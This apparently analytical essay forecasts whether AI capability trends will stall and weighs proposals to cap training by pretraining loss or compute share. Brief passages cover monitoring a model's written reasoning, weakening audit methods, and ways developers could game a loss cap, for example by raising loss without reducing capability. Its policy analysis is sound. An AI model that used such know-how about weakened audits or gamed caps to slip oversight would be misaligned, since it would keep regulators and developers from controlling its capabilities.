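The boost from reinforcement learning ends once its share of compute stops rising, which makes it the clearest case of a factor that developers can use up. Developers keep the gains, though. If time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months, they stay about ten times as long as they would have been on the older trend, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*. That puts them about two years ahead.

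A reader who commented on the post thought the boost was already over. By this reader's account, horizons at 80% success stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly, and returned to roughly their earlier slope after o3 in April 2025, while 50% horizons kept climbing at the faster pace. If so, the headline measure missed a slowdown in reliability. METR later found a 3.6-month doubling time, but only for the 50% horizon, so the finding doesn't test that claim.

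The time-horizon curve may be more likely to end because METR can't keep measuring it than because models stop improving. Kinniment and colleagues put the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of their November update. Timing people on month-long tasks is slow and expensive. Other tests have already become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from low single digits to nearly full marks in two years on SWE-bench, which asks them to fix real software bugs, and from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months on CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce published research. Either score, plotted alone, would now look like a plateau in ability.

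### When AI does the research

AI progress has already sped up at least once without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. As nostalgebraist points out, nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because agents were not yet good enough. The likely cause was reinforcement learning, which produced a one-time increase in the rate of progress.

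AI that does AI research could steepen the line repeatedly, because each better model would speed up work on the next. Whether it does depends on two opposing effects. Let S be the level of AI capability, a the strength with which better AI speeds up research, and b the strength with which further progress gets harder. The growth rate is then proportional to

S^(a − b),

and each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. If a is larger than b, doublings get shorter and the curve bends upward. If b is larger, the curve flattens even though AI is helping. Doublings that get 10% shorter each time, the upward case in the forecast for November 2027, need a − b to be only about 0.15.

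The measured gain from the first effect is smaller on measures that are closer to progress itself. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. METR estimated that in October capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, partly for other reasons.

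One reason is that some work doesn't get faster. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. An eightfold gain on 57% of the work gives a doubling overall. Even if that 57% took no time at all, the overall gain would be only 2.3-fold. Going further requires AI to take over the rest, which at Anthropic is mostly choosing problems and judging results.

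There is some evidence that AI is starting to do AI research. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test favours the models, and only the change over time is informative. In another test, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two researchers had closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

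Chipmaking is a discouraging precedent for AI speeding up its own development. Engineers have used earlier chips to design new ones for decades, but this did not shorten Moore's two-year doubling over the long run, and Intel had to keep raising its research budget as progress got harder. AI could differ because it may replace the researchers as well as their tools, but it will still need compute for experiments, and chip supply grows at its own pace.

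*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines the further objection that part of what companies count as better algorithms may come from growing compute, because some training methods help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. That part would disappear if compute stopped growing. Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He has no company data to confirm this and asks the companies to publish it.

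Anthropic itself says the trend could stall, either because the exponentials turn out to be S-curves or because chips, power or research judgement run short. It considers this unlikely because growth has not slowed on any of its measures so far. Koomey's contacts at Intel were equally confident in 2012, although efficiency growth had already been slow for a decade. The better argument for Anthropic's confidence is that it has several independent measures and checks them more often.

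### A decision to stop

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree to limits on their models, which is not how any of the hardware laws ended. Developers would not exceed a maximum level of capability, measured by pretraining loss and other tests, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki named neither a level nor a starting date.

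In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, along with further weakening of the methods developers now use to audit models. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take about three years. How long developers have to agree on a limit therefore depends on whether the faster rate lasts.

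Kaplan answered in December with Anthropic's loss curve and several objections. Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so developers facing a cap on pretraining would put more effort into that later stage, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Another worry, reported by Lorica, is that companies could use the pause to find better training methods. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so their numbers aren't comparable.

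A shared test set would solve only part of that last problem, because the companies cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one model reads a file as 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.76 per token. An equally good model that cuts the file into 1,300 tokens would have a loss of 0.58 per token and seem to have already passed the danger range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

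*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself conceded: comparisons are difficult, the proposal neglects later training, loss is only distantly related to any particular dangerous ability, and nobody knows how low it can go. The paper adds that companies could cheat by raising a model's loss without making it less capable. For example, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one. Auditors would catch that trick, but there are subtler ones.

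Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, meaning progress that piles up unused. If a cap stops large training runs but not research, developers keep finding better methods, and growth jumps when the cap is lifted or one company breaks it. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where, if gw is right, two years of research went into the models almost at once in 2026. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they think a delay is worth having even if some of it is lost later, but they want a third party to judge compliance.

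Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Pachocki's essay implicitly challenges measures of how much research AI does, since he recommends loss partly because it works however automated research has become. He also argues that developers may not be testing for the abilities that appear next, which is a weakness of any limit based on specific tests.

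*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a rival plan, which would limit the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Compute is easier to count than capability, but companies under a cap could still gain from better methods. The cap would also create an overhang, because companies could move the chips back to making models more capable.

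Voluntary stops have already begun to complicate the data. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called "a real competitive cost". If rival companies agreed on a limit, their curves would level off at about the same value, as they would at a physical limit. Spending would distinguish the two, since at a physical limit it keeps rising to little effect. A sharp jump after the limit lifted would also suggest that the companies had chosen to stop.

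### Warning signs

Several things happened around the hardware slowdowns that a forecaster could have watched for, though some became visible only after growth had slowed.

The first is a long gap between a demonstration and a product. Seagate demonstrated heat-assisted recording about eight years before disk density slowed. But tape makers took 16 years to turn a demonstration into a product and still kept to their roadmap, so a long gap is a warning only when the current method is close to its limit and the replacement isn't ready. For AI, the equivalent is a training method that works in a small experiment but fails in a full-size model. Anthropic's weak-supervision result, for example, did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One such failure means little, but a growing number of them just as reinforcement learning reaches its full share of compute would be a reason to expect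 slower growth.

Gains from stacking are another sign that a growth curve is ending. Disk makers added platters when they couldn't pack bits much closer, and Nvidia put two pieces of silicon in one GPU. The AI counterpart is spending more compute on each task, by letting a model reason for longer or running many copies of it. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) finds that some models now keep improving with far more compute per task than they used per task in training. Scores can then rise without a better model, but each answer costs more.

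But stacking is not always a bad sign. Stacking memory cells kept flash density growing by about 30% a year because adding a layer cost much less than making another chip, whereas adding platters to disk drives saved far less. To tell which case AI resembles, forecasters could compare models at a fixed cost per task. If only the expensive settings improve, the growth comes from spending more per task.

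Slipping roadmaps are the easiest sign of a slowdown to see from outside. Seagate repeatedly postponed its heat-assisted drives, but density growth had already slowed by then, so the delays confirmed the slowdown more than they predicted it. The chip industry's international roadmap has delayed wires with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance from one wire to the next) from 2028 to 2033. For AI, the dates to watch are those for data centres and their chips. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects that companies will not finish most of the Rubin Ultra systems, which Nvidia announced for 2027, until 2029. He considers that lag normal, so a further delay would be the warning.

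Delayed models are harder to interpret. A company may delay one because training went badly, because it lacks chips, or because it has decided to wait, as OpenAI did in September. Outsiders could tell these causes apart if companies published each model's training compute and loss, and the dates of any pauses.
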